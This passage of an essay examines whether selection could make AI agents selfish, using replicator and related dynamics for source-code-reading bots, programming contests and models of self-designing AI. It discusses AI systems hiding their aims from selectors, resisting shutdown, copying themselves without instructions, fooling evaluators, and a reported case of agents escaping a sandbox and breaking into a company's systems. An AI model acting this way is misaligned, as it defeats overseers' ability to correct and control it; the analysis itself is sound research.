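Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders of many kinds of dog have selected for obedience and killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. This process involved variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but the outcome was the opposite of selfish. They argue that AI systems are in the same position so far, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself with small changes and competing with other models in the wild.

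Competition between companies doesn't change this by itself. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its makers understand it less well.

They also warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could have complete control over its AI systems' reproduction and select them for their ability to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

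One objection is that an intelligent system might work out what its selectors want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out selfish aims arising in some other way. Boudry and Friederich leave aside the best-known alternative, which is that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal.

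Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", and selection over many generations could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent systems to plan their own development if they can, rather than leave it to blind selection.

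Hendrycks's example of the AI that is painful to remove is harder for Boudry and Friederich to answer. The company in that example deliberately chooses which systems to keep, but it doesn't choose them for being hard to remove. Darwin called this unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention the category, but their argument focuses on the difference between blind selection and foresight. People who control reproduction can select against a trait, but they will do so only if they notice the trait and mind it.

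### The exchange of 2026

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the dispute in 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. The distinction matches Boudry and Friederich's, but the three think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

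In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them. One objection is that farmers breed animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which human control depends on. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, however strong it gets, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet gains new ways to act as it improves.

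Another objection is that nobody centrally controls a model once its developer publishes the weights. Users, hobbyists and criminals can all copy and modify it, and they may select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that these people are acting as many separate breeders, which is not blind selection, and that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced crops and dog breeds. He expects the differing aims of the people modifying AI to make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

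They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions produce further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that success means scoring well on coding tests that people chose, so people still decide which versions reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour are likely to miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They claim only that this ability could make the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and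 Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but ask for measurable thresholds, so that a regulator could tell when a system has crossed from one to the other.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders had always worked from outward traits without knowing the underlying genetics. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. One reader objected that the boundary had already collapsed when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, however, the agents would also have to reproduce outside human control.

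*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people help to restore AI instances. In the model, selection favours behaviour that benefits people only if people direct their help accurately enough to the instances that behave this way, and AI lineages continue to depend on that help. If accuracy falls below a minimum, selection favours none of this behaviour, even when AI lineages can't restore themselves. This supports Müller and his colleagues on one point. Dog breeders can see which dogs bite, but control over reproduction doesn't help much if people can't tell which AI systems deserve copying.

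### Does the replicator equation need natural selection?

The dispute conflates whether selection will make AI agents selfish with whether their spread follows the replicator equation. In Claim 2, the equation holds exactly, yet FairBot, which cooperates with its own kind, drives out DefectBot. Such agents may still treat people badly, because two agents can cooperate with each other at a customer's expense. Selection in Hendrycks's sense could also make agents selfish without following the equation, for instance if the agents that are hardest to remove spread regardless of what they earn.

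To see what the equation does require, let nᵢ be the number of running agents of design i, and let gᵢ be the rate at which that number grows. If xᵢ is the design's share of all running agents and ḡ is the average growth rate, weighted by share, then

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

This is just arithmetic, and it is true of anything that can be counted. It becomes the replicator equation if

gᵢ = a + b(Ax)ᵢ,

where (Ax)ᵢ is the design's expected payoff, b is a positive number, and both a and b are the same for every design. The term a, which could represent growth in the whole market, cancels out. The size of b sets only the speed.

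The replicator equation does not require blind selection or accidental variation. A breeder who copied agents in proportion to their earnings would produce exactly the dynamics it describes. If designs with higher payoffs always grow faster, but not in strict proportion to payoff, FairBot still displaces DefectBot when only those two are present, though perhaps at a different speed. A population of three or more types may also reach a different outcome.

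The equation also requires a population, so it can apply only to what happens to agent designs once people start running and copying them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. But gradient descent adjusts one model and doesn't make some agents more common than others.

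Several of Boudry and Friederich's points are therefore not objections to using the equation. It assumes that copies behave alike and has no mutation term, so accurate copying suits it. A population of computer viruses that never mutate is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, yet the equation could describe it very well. The size of a change doesn't matter either, because the equation treats a new type the same way whether it differs from the old ones by one line of code or every line.

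Deliberate redesign can change the payoff table in a replicator equation, but population shares still follow payoffs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations whose inherited behaviour is fixed, populations that learn and pass on what they learned, and populations whose members generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In a simple case with two lineages, let q be the first lineage's share of the population, f₁ the fraction of its members that choose the action that succeeds in this generation, and f̄ the same fraction for the whole population. Only members that choose the successful action reproduce, so the lineage's next share is qf₁/f̄. This rule is the same for all three kinds of population, but learning and searching among variants change f₁ from one generation to the next.

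The other three points do bear on the equation. Transfer between lineages affects what counts as a type. If a company copies a rival's whole program, it adds to the number of that type, and the equation can treat this as imitation. If it copies only part, the result may be a new type. If it puts CliqueBot's rule into its own product, the texts don't match, so the product and the original CliqueBots defect against each other. If it uses FairBot's rule instead, its product cooperates with existing FairBots, as long as each can find the necessary proof. So cooperation with FairBots can spread when companies copy only the rule, while cooperation with CliqueBots requires copying the whole program.

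How much success depends on an individual's own features also matters. This is one of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, which Boudry and Friederich list but don't discuss further. Hendrycks's browser example illustrates it, because Internet Explorer benefited for years from Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. An agent bundled with popular software could spread in the same way regardless of its payoffs.

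The most serious problem for the equation is that people choose what spreads, and they may want something other than high payoffs. Take a population in which a share x is CooperateBot and the rest is DefectBot, and suppose that buyers' liking for agents that never cheat adds an amount s to CooperateBot's growth rate. Then

ẋ = x(1 − x)(s − b(1 + x)).

When s is zero, CooperateBot dies out, as it does in the ordinary model. When s is 1.5b, it grows when its share is below one half and shrinks when its share is above one half, so the population settles at an even mix. When s is 2b or more, CooperateBot takes over.

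Counting the buyers' liking as part of the payoff could make the equation work. But with s at 1.5b, cooperating with a defector would then be worth 1.5, while defecting against one is worth 1, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The five claims depend on the original payoffs, so they apply to real agents only if the payoffs from games between agents have a large enough influence on which designs people copy.

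In his July essay, Boudry goes further and denies any such influence. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone, because there is no feedback loop of differential replication. If the same were true of everything that agents gain from their dealings, b would be zero and the equation would explain none of their spread. But this is hard to reconcile with his paper with Friederich, in which they describe consumers making some product lines flourish and others die out, and allow that companies may win customers by manipulating them. An agent that gets better deals for its owner, honestly or otherwise, could attract more owners. How strong that effect is remains an open question about markets.

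Growth would follow payoff most closely among feral agents, which would keep what they earned and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. Their growth would not depend on buyers, and it would follow payoff at least until the agents began to redesign themselves. For now, growth depends on people's decisions, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that even AIs that design their own successors will at first depend on people to allocate computing power.

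## What changes when strategies are designed?

Under the replicator equation, an absent type never appears, however well it would do. A population of CooperateBots stays as it is, even though a DefectBot would earn 5 there while each CooperateBot earns 3. A designer can see that opportunity and write the DefectBot.

Language models can also design strategies. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had them rewrite programs that play a three-a-side maritime version of capture the flag. They started from four handwritten programs, kept the versions that scored best and added each new champion to the opponents for later versions. They report that the rewritten programs used tactics absent from all four originals, such as locking players into roles. The best set-up won 62% of its games against opponents that were not used in the search.

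### Equations that add new types

Two standard equations, both covered in Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey, allow absent types to enter. In best-response dynamics, a steady trickle of the population switches to whichever type would earn most against the current mix:

ẋ = b(x) − x,

where b(x) is a population made up entirely of that best reply. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation, or BNN, is less demanding. Let kᵢ be the amount by which type i's expected payoff exceeds the population average, or zero if it doesn't. Then

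ẋᵢ = kᵢ − xᵢ(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ).

In Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, every type that would beat the average gains share, even from zero, and all types give up share in proportion to their current share to make room. This describes designers who write any program that would do better than average, and write more of it when the margin is bigger. Best-response dynamics describe designers who always find the best program.

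BNN and best-response dynamics both introduce DefectBot into a population of CooperateBots immediately. They also speed up the invasion of defectors in Claim 1. If x is CliqueBot's share of a population of CliqueBots and DefectBots, the replicator equation is ẋ = 2x²(1 − x), BNN gives ẋ = 2x(1 − x)², and best-response dynamics give ẋ = 1 − x. The table shows how long CliqueBot takes to reach half the population.

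| CliqueBot's starting share | Replicator | BNN | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 502 | 4.0 | 0.69 |

The three equations measure time differently, so their times are mainly useful for comparison within a column. With a tenth as many CliqueBots at the start, the replicator process takes about ten times as long, BNN takes about 40% longer, and best-response dynamics take almost the same time. The replicator process slows down because it spreads strategies by copying and there are few CliqueBots to copy, but a designer can write a CliqueBot without copying one.

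Neither equation reliably starts the invasion, though. A lone CliqueBot has no advantage among DefectBots, so BNN leaves the population unchanged. Under best-response dynamics, CliqueBot ties with DefectBot as a best reply, so the population can move towards CliqueBot but doesn't have to. The first pair of CliqueBots has to come from luck or from designers who look beyond the current mix of strategies.

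### Results that carry over, and one that does not

Strict equilibria stay stable under both equations. Near a strict equilibrium, the resident type has a higher payoff than any other, so it is the only best reply and the only type with an above-average payoff. Both equations therefore move the population back to the equilibrium.

This holds provided that the disturbance is small, as the replicator equation also requires, and that the equilibrium is strict against every program designers could write, not only those on the modeller's list. CliqueBot meets the second condition because no program with a different text does as well against it as a copy does. So Claim 4, that exact-copy programs persist and shut out other cooperators, still holds when new designs arrive. The return to equilibrium can be slow, however. When DefectBots make up 1% of a CliqueBot population, their share takes about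 50 units of time to halve under BNN, compared with 0.35 under the replicator equation.

The elimination of strictly dominated strategies doesn't carry over so well. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against every opponent. The replicator equation always removes such a strategy if the better one is present, because the ratio of their shares keeps falling. Hofbauer and the economist William Sandholm proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* (2011) that a large class of other equations fails to do this in some games. They required four things of an equation:

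- its rates of change vary continuously with payoffs and shares;
- whenever the shares are changing, types with higher payoffs tend to grow;
- the population rests only at Nash equilibria;
- away from a Nash equilibrium, an absent type that would be a best reply enters.

BNN meets all four conditions. The replicator equation fails the last two, and best-response dynamics fail the first because the best reply can change abruptly. Both do eliminate strictly dominated strategies.

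Hofbauer and Sandholm show that an inferior strategy can survive, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the strategies' shares of the population cycle forever. They add a copy of scissors that earns slightly less than scissors against every opponent. Whenever paper is common, scissors and its copy both earn well above the average, so both gain share. Because the cycle keeps making paper common again, the copy survives.

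Among programs, an equivalent would be a FairBot with clumsy code, which makes the same moves as the original but takes a little more compute to run. Designers who wrote anything better than average would keep producing this clumsy version if the population kept cycling, but it would disappear if the population settled at a Nash equilibrium.

The result barely weakens the five claims, because strict dominance is rare when programs can read each other's code. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with X's exact text and defects against everything else. Against that opponent, X would score at least 3 and every other program at most 1. So a program can be strictly dominated only when the list of allowed programs is limited.

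### Erosion and full cooperation with new designs

Under BNN, the erosion in Claim 3 can begin without drift. Suppose a FairBot population contains a share d of DefectBots and no CooperateBots. The average payoff is 3 − 4d + 2d². A CooperateBot would earn 3 − 3d, which is less than FairBot's 3 − 2d but above the average whenever d is below one half. BNN adds every type that beats the average, so CooperateBots would enter. If designers choose among only these three programs and DefectBot starts at 10%, CooperateBot makes up about a fifth of the population by the time DefectBot has fallen to 1%. DefectBots start to gain only when CooperateBots reach one half, so drift would have to produce the rest of the increase.

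Whether design causes or prevents this erosion depends on how well designers search for strategies. More skilful designers would prevent it. FairBot and PrudentBot are the best replies when a few DefectBots are present, and PrudentBot is the best reply once any CooperateBots appear, because it exploits them. Even under BNN, adding PrudentBot to the list of strategies almost stops the erosion, because PrudentBot enters faster than CooperateBot, and once its share passes roughly a third of DefectBot's, CooperateBot earns less than average.

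The experiment behind Claim 5, on reaching full cooperation, did not allow newly designed programs to enter. In 985 of Duclaux and colleagues' 1,000 runs, the final mix included TitForTatBot, which copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot. A designer could exploit this with a program that checks its opponent's text, defects against TitForTatBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot, DupocBot and its own copies. TitForTatBot would cooperate with the new program because the new program cooperates with CooperateBot. DupocBot would cooperate too, because proving that the new program cooperates with it only requires following a comparison of two texts. If TitForTatBot's share is t, the new program earns 2 + t while the residents earn 2, so it can invade.

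The newcomer drives out TitForTatBot, and a similar program could then drive out CooperateBot, but neither can exploit DupocBot. Once TitForTatBot and CooperateBot are gone, programs with different lists of approved texts defect against each other, while DupocBot cooperates with all of them. New designs therefore affect which cooperators survive more than whether cooperation survives, at least while DupocBot is common.

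### Designers who plan ahead and act together

In all three equations, growth depends on the current population. A few designers who know about each other can also consider what the others will submit. They are then playing Tennenholtz's program game directly, which has many equilibria. Payoff-driven growth no longer selects among these equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the designers expect of one another and whether they can communicate.

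Take 20 designers who each run one agent, and suppose all 20 agents are DefectBots. Each agent meets the other 19 equally often.

- If one designer switches to CliqueBot, that agent still earns 1.
- If five switch to the same CliqueBot, each of the five earns 1 + 2 × 4/19, or about 1.42.
- If all 20 switch, everyone earns 3.

No designer who has joined gains by switching back. The five designers must agree on an exact text if they use CliqueBot, but only on the rule if they use FairBot. A company that releases many copies at once could do the same without partners.

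The test for evolutionary stability is of little use for judging coordinated groups of designers, because it adds one new type at a tiny share of the population. A coordinated group can be large enough to cross an invasion barrier. If all 20 designers use the same CliqueBot and 11 of them switch together to a different one, the 11 earn about 2.05 each and the other nine about 1.84. The new version would then take over. But everyone earned 3 before the switch, so the 11 would need a reason other than these payoffs to make it.

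A group can also include several types that help each other. Claim 2 relies on no single newcomer being able to earn more than 3 in a population of FairBots. But suppose a designer adds two programs that both act like FairBot towards outsiders. When the two meet, one, the feeder, cooperates and the other, the leader, defects. With feeders at share s and leaders at share m, a leader earns 3 + 2s, a feeder earns 3 − 3m and a FairBot earns 3. The leaders' share grows until the feeders run out. For every three percentage points of share that the feeders lose, leaders gain about two and FairBots about one. The combined share of feeders and leaders falls, so this helps the designer only if they care more about the leaders' share than the total.

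### Three contests

The Southampton team that won the 2004 iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contest used this method. The contest recreated two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run about 20 years earlier. Programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against each opponent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could react to earlier moves but couldn't read each other's code, and a small random fraction of moves were reversed. The organisers invited people to submit as many programs as they liked.

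*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes an entry of four teams of 28 programs each. Team members recognised each other by a fixed sequence of opening moves, protected by an error-correcting code because some moves would be reversed. They cooperated with each other, defected against strangers, and kept cooperating with their team's leader while it defected. Against everyone else, the leader played tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. One of the leaders won, scoring 13% more than the best program outside the four teams.

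The 2005 contest allowed each institution at most 20 programs, and many more people submitted teams. Programs from different teams took three of the top four places in the version without reversed moves. Southampton won the version with reversed moves by 5%.

One program's top score doesn't show that its team would spread, so Rogers and colleagues ran their own tests against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten reversed. The team's leader averaged 2.57 points per round, its four supporters about 2.29, and the best outsider 2.22. In a version where winners of random pairings filled the next generation, a team member took over in 94% of runs.

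The supporters did well because reversed moves kept spoiling cooperation among the other programs, while team members still cooperated with each other. Without reversed moves, ordinary programs cooperate reliably and supporters usually score badly, as the feeders do among FairBots. The result is good evidence for Claim 1's basic idea that a small group whose members can recognise each other can prosper where others struggle to cooperate. But the signal was a sequence of moves, which an outsider could in principle have copied, so the team had members defect if a supposed teammate stopped cooperating.

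The 2013 contest on LessWrong, an online forum, was much closer to Tennenholtz's game. Each person could submit only one short program, which received its opponent's source code and returned a move within ten seconds. Every program played one round against each of the others. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36, ignored the opponent's code and chose moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

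Much of that ranking was luck. Three programs that always cooperated, and so behaved identically, scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third, with an average of 35.0. The top program, which averaged 37.1, cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Programs that ran it to predict its move could exceed their own time limit and score 0 instead of 1, as its designer intended. The runner-up, which averaged 36.2, had defected against everyone in the original tournament, though its designer meant it to copy its opponents' behaviour and had expected more programs like it.

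Cooperation through source code did badly in this contest, but the rules put it at a disadvantage. No program played its own copy, entrants couldn't share code, and successful programs didn't multiply. A CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself, would have had no partners. Claim 1 implies that conditional cooperators need partners, and this field had few. Real programs can also be very different from the ones in the theorems. One entrant knowingly submitted a program that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

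In *The Darwin Game* (2020), held on the same forum, successful programs did multiply. Each entry started with 100 copies, and its share of the total points in one round became its share of the population in the next. This is the replicator equation in discrete steps. On each turn, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose a whole number from 0 to 5. Each scored their own number if the two added up to 5 or less, and nothing otherwise. Two cooperative programs could average 2.5 by taking turns at 2 and 3, and a program automatically received 2.5 against its own copy. Programs could read their opponent's code, and the organiser encouraged entrants to coordinate.

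Several entrants formed a clique whose programs, the CloneBots, shared code that checked whether an opponent was another clone, cooperated if so, and became harsher towards outsiders as the game went on. Each member could add private code that would take over from round 90, when the agreement expired. According to *The Darwin Game*, one entrant who refused to join called the arrangement "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium" and asked how surprised the others would be if somebody got past the check.

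A player called Multicore joined the clique and spent over eight hours looking for a flaw. The check broke each program into lines and compared them, but it treated one rare character as the end of a line, which Python does not. Multicore used that character to turn part of the shared code into a comment. The check found the lines it expected, while Python skipped them and ran Multicore's own strategy. The resulting program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, cooperated with the clones and could use any strategy against other programs. Multicore also persuaded two people to submit simple programs that EarlyBirdMimicBot could exploit.

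In the official results of *The Darwin Game*, EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually replaced every other program. The clique didn't last until round 90. By the entrants' account, the second-place program never read its opponent's code and tried to settle into a pattern of 2s and 3s.

CliqueBot's exact comparison would have kept imitators out. The CloneBots had to allow for differences because each member wanted private code, and this made it possible for Multicore to imitate them. A clique of rival designers faces this problem whenever its members want their programs to differ.

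The clique's hostility also mattered. Commenting on an earlier unofficial run in *The Darwin Game*, one player said that clones without "critical mass" would suffer more from this hostility than their opponents would. That is the threshold in Claim 4, below which exact-copy programs lose to a rival group. The clones gained less from recognising each other here than they would have among DefectBots, because many outsiders were willing to cooperate anyway. But the outcome wasn't inevitable, since the clique won one of two earlier runs in which the game software had errors, and the official version ran only once.

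### AIs that design their successors

People designed the programs in all three contests. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris considers AI systems that write their own successors. His model is a directed tree whose root is the first program. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might write, and each branch has a probability. No program appears twice.

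Each program n also has a fitness fₙ, the computing power that people give to its descendants. Boudry and Friederich's breeders thus keep control of reproduction in this model, but the programs decide what the offspring are like. If Qₘₙ is the probability that program n writes program m, the amount yₘ of program m in the next generation is

yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t).

Long-run success depends on what a program's descendants achieve. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation. After three it is smaller, 2 against 2.25, and after ten it makes up only about 5% of the total. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

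gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

where Zₙ(s) is the size of program n's line s generations after starting from one unit. It is the line's average growth factor per generation in the long run, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Any branch whose exponent falls below that of the first program shrinks towards a share of zero.

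Mean fitness need not rise in this model. When types are fixed and each has a constant fitness, selection favours the fitter types and raises mean fitness in every generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. But if each program writes exactly one successor, and each successor is a little worse, there is nothing to select from and fitness can fall to zero. Harris asks why an AI would design a worse successor, and suggests that a temporary loss of fitness might be a step towards later success.

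His remedy is a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a probability η (eta) of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further copies of itself. Under this condition, if fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest value that the tree can reach. For example, if the limit is 2 and η is 5%, unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their offspring to the locked group in each generation, so the unlocked group can grow by a factor of at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Locked copies of a program with fitness 1.95 outgrow the unlocked group, and locked copies of any fitter program outgrow those. A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of producing an equally fit successor, sets a lower bound on long-run growth but lets mean fitness keep fluctuating.

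Without an upper limit on fitness, locking isn't enough, because a new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its descendants swamp the population even if most of them have no fitness at all. High fitness may also be the wrong goal. If people allocate computing power by judgment, and fooling them adds to a program's fitness independently of its real ability, the population under locking ends up with as much real ability and skill at deception as the tree allows. Harris suggests that objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though programs might still learn to game the tests.

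Harris notes that the model leaves out, among other things, communication, coalitions, strategic interaction between lines and the merging of codebases. Programs in the model also can't change how they design successors in response to other AIs' code or behaviour. For source-reading strategies, the main gap is that a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are running. A locked CooperateBot's fitness would depend on this, since it scores 3 against other CooperateBots and 0 against DefectBots. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the games behind the five claims.

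Keeping old copies would still help with Claim 3. If defectors took over after drift had removed the last FairBot, a designer with a stored copy could release FairBot again, and it would start spreading if it had enough partners.

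## Are successful designs copied as the models assume?

Once a designer has written a strategy, it spreads only if people run more copies of it. This copying can follow the replicator equation exactly, even though agents have no offspring, but only if people choose what to copy in a particular way. Studies of open AI models and agent add-ons now show a good deal about what people copy, much less about why, and almost nothing about how the copies treat each other.

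### From imitation to the replicator equation

Suppose every agent has an owner who reviews its design now and then. At each review, the owner compares the agent with one other, picked at random. The owner adopts the other agent's design only if it earned more, and then with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by 5, the largest gap possible with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Economists call this rule proportional imitation.

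Let πᵢ be short for (Ax)ᵢ, the expected payoff to design i, and measure time so that each owner makes one review per unit on average. Then, for any two designs i and j,

- if i earns more, a share xⱼxᵢ(πᵢ − πⱼ)/5 of the population switches from j to i;
- if j earns more, a share xᵢxⱼ(πⱼ − πᵢ)/5 switches from i to j.

Either way, the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ)/5, which is negative when j earns more. Adding up the flows from every other design gives

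ẋᵢ = (xᵢ/5) Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/5,

where π̄ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation at one fifth of its usual speed. In the even mix of CooperateBot and DefectBot, for example, the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3. Half of the CooperateBot owners look at a DefectBot, and 30% of those switch, which moves 7.5% of the population in one round of reviews. The equation gives the same figure: ½ × (1.5 − 2.25)/5 = −0.075.

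Owners don't need to know long-run average payoffs to copy designs as the models assume. They can compare the payoffs from a single meeting each. Luck will sometimes mislead them, but the errors cancel out because the chance of switching rises linearly with the payoff gap. Fontanari (2024) gives an elementary proof for this case in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*.

*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) also justifies proportional imitation. Schlag looked for the best rule for someone who chooses between uncertain options, remembers only the latest round, and sees one other person's choice and payoff. He required that the rule never lower the expected payoff, whatever the options turn out to be. That excludes trying anything unseen, since it might be the worst option available. Proportional imitation was the best of the remaining rules.

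The more obvious rule of copying anyone who did better fails his test. Suppose design A always earns 2, while design B earns 5 with a probability of 45% and otherwise 0, for a higher average of 2.25. An owner of B who looks at A switches 55% of the time, and an owner of A who looks at B switches only 45% of the time, so A spreads. Under proportional imitation, B's owners switch 22% of the time and A's owners 27%, so B spreads.

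#### What the derivation needs

Owners need to see some payoffs, but fewer than the rule suggests. The chapter *Mean Dynamics* in the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* derives the same equation from two simpler rules. In one, owners copy a random agent with a probability that rises as their own payoff falls, so they don't need to know what other agents earn. In the other, they ignore their own payoff and copy a random agent with a probability that rises with what that agent earned.

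The payoff must also come from the agent's dealings and have a known range. A company can see that a rival is profitable without knowing whether the rival's agent is the reason. Schlag shows that without upper and lower limits on payoffs, no rule that responds to payoffs can pass his test. Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma have such limits, but those of a business may not.

Copying has to be complete too, since the equation assumes that copies play alike.

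Schlag assumes that owners have very short memories, and he explicitly excludes anyone who can learn over many rounds. Companies that log their agents' results and run tests before switching can do better than his rule. Proportional imitation could still be a reasonable approximation, but there is little direct evidence for it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which uses the rule to model people, acknowledges that it "remains a modeling assumption".

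A little random experimentation can make a design spread much faster. If 1% of reviews end in a random choice between CliqueBot and DefectBot, CliqueBot goes from nothing to half the population in about 37 rounds of reviews. With pure proportional imitation, it would take about 257 rounds, even from a 1% start.

### Copying the top earner or the most popular design

Other ways of copying give different equations. If owners know each design's average payoff and always switch to the better one, the size of the payoff gap doesn't affect how fast a design spreads. CliqueBot's share among DefectBots then follows ẋ = x(1 − x) and grows from 1% to half the population in under five rounds. This changes the speed of CliqueBot's spread but not its direction, so Claim 1 (entry) still holds.

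Copying the single highest earner can make defectors spread when they would decline under the replicator equation. Suppose 1,000 agents include 100 CooperateBots and 10 DefectBots, and the rest are FairBots. DefectBots average about 1.4, so their share shrinks under the replicator equation. But if everyone copies whoever got the highest payoff in the latest round, there is a 65% chance that at least one DefectBot met a CooperateBot and got 5, which no FairBot can match. Defectors could therefore enter long before CooperateBots reach the one-half threshold in Claim 3 (erosion). People who copy from success stories or a list of record results follow a similar rule.

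*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies a model in which people choose between two strategies by copying the highest earner. The people belong to several groups, and the same strategy can pay one group more than another, so the highest earner's strategy is not always the best one for whoever copies it. In small populations, the share of people using each strategy can fluctuate forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that these fluctuations shrink towards zero as the population grows, and that the large-population limit always settles down. That limit is not the replicator equation and can settle on a different mix of strategies.

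People also copy what is popular. Popularity already affects copying in the replicator equation, since an owner who looks at a random agent is more likely to see a common design. Conformist copying adds a preference for designs because they are common. The software library *DyPy* (2020) models this by combining a design's payoff (weight 1 − γ) with a score for its popularity (weight γ). When γ is 1, payoffs don't matter and the initial shares decide which design wins.

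Even a small γ creates a barrier for newcomers. Let the popularity score be 5 times a design's share, so that it covers the same range as the payoffs. CliqueBot's advantage over DefectBot is then

2(1 − γ)x + 5γ(2x − 1).

With γ at 10%, this is positive only when CliqueBot has more than about 18% of the population. Conformity makes Claim 1 much harder to satisfy, but it helps against erosion. FairBot and CooperateBot earn the same when there are no defectors, so a preference for the more common design reduces CooperateBot's share whenever it is in the minority.

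Research on ordinary cooperators and defectors, who can't read code, shows that conformity can hinder or help cooperation. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (2009) reports the negative effect in networks where a few members have a great many links. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, found that the right proportion of conformists protects clusters of cooperators by smoothing their edges.

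Real owners probably use several of these rules, and a mixture of rules can produce results that no single rule would. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that in certain games a mixture of two learning rules almost always reaches an equilibrium that populations using either rule alone almost never reach. Even an arbitrarily small chance of using the other rule can be enough. This is a bigger problem for Claim 5 (destination), which involves eight types, than for Claims 1 and 2, which involve only two at a time.

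### Family trees of open models

The largest study of how AI designs descend from one another covers model weights. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Many of these records list the model the developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own.

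Laufer and colleagues treat each model's metadata, a short structured record of details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They turned each record into a list of terms, gave more weight to terms that are rare elsewhere, and measured how much two models' lists overlap. For this comparison they used only models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, and left out models merged from several parents. They found the same pattern with other measures and with the models' longer descriptions.

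Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If each child inherited its parent's traits with a few random changes, the opposite would be true, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Laufer and colleagues conclude that developers tend to change models in the same direction.

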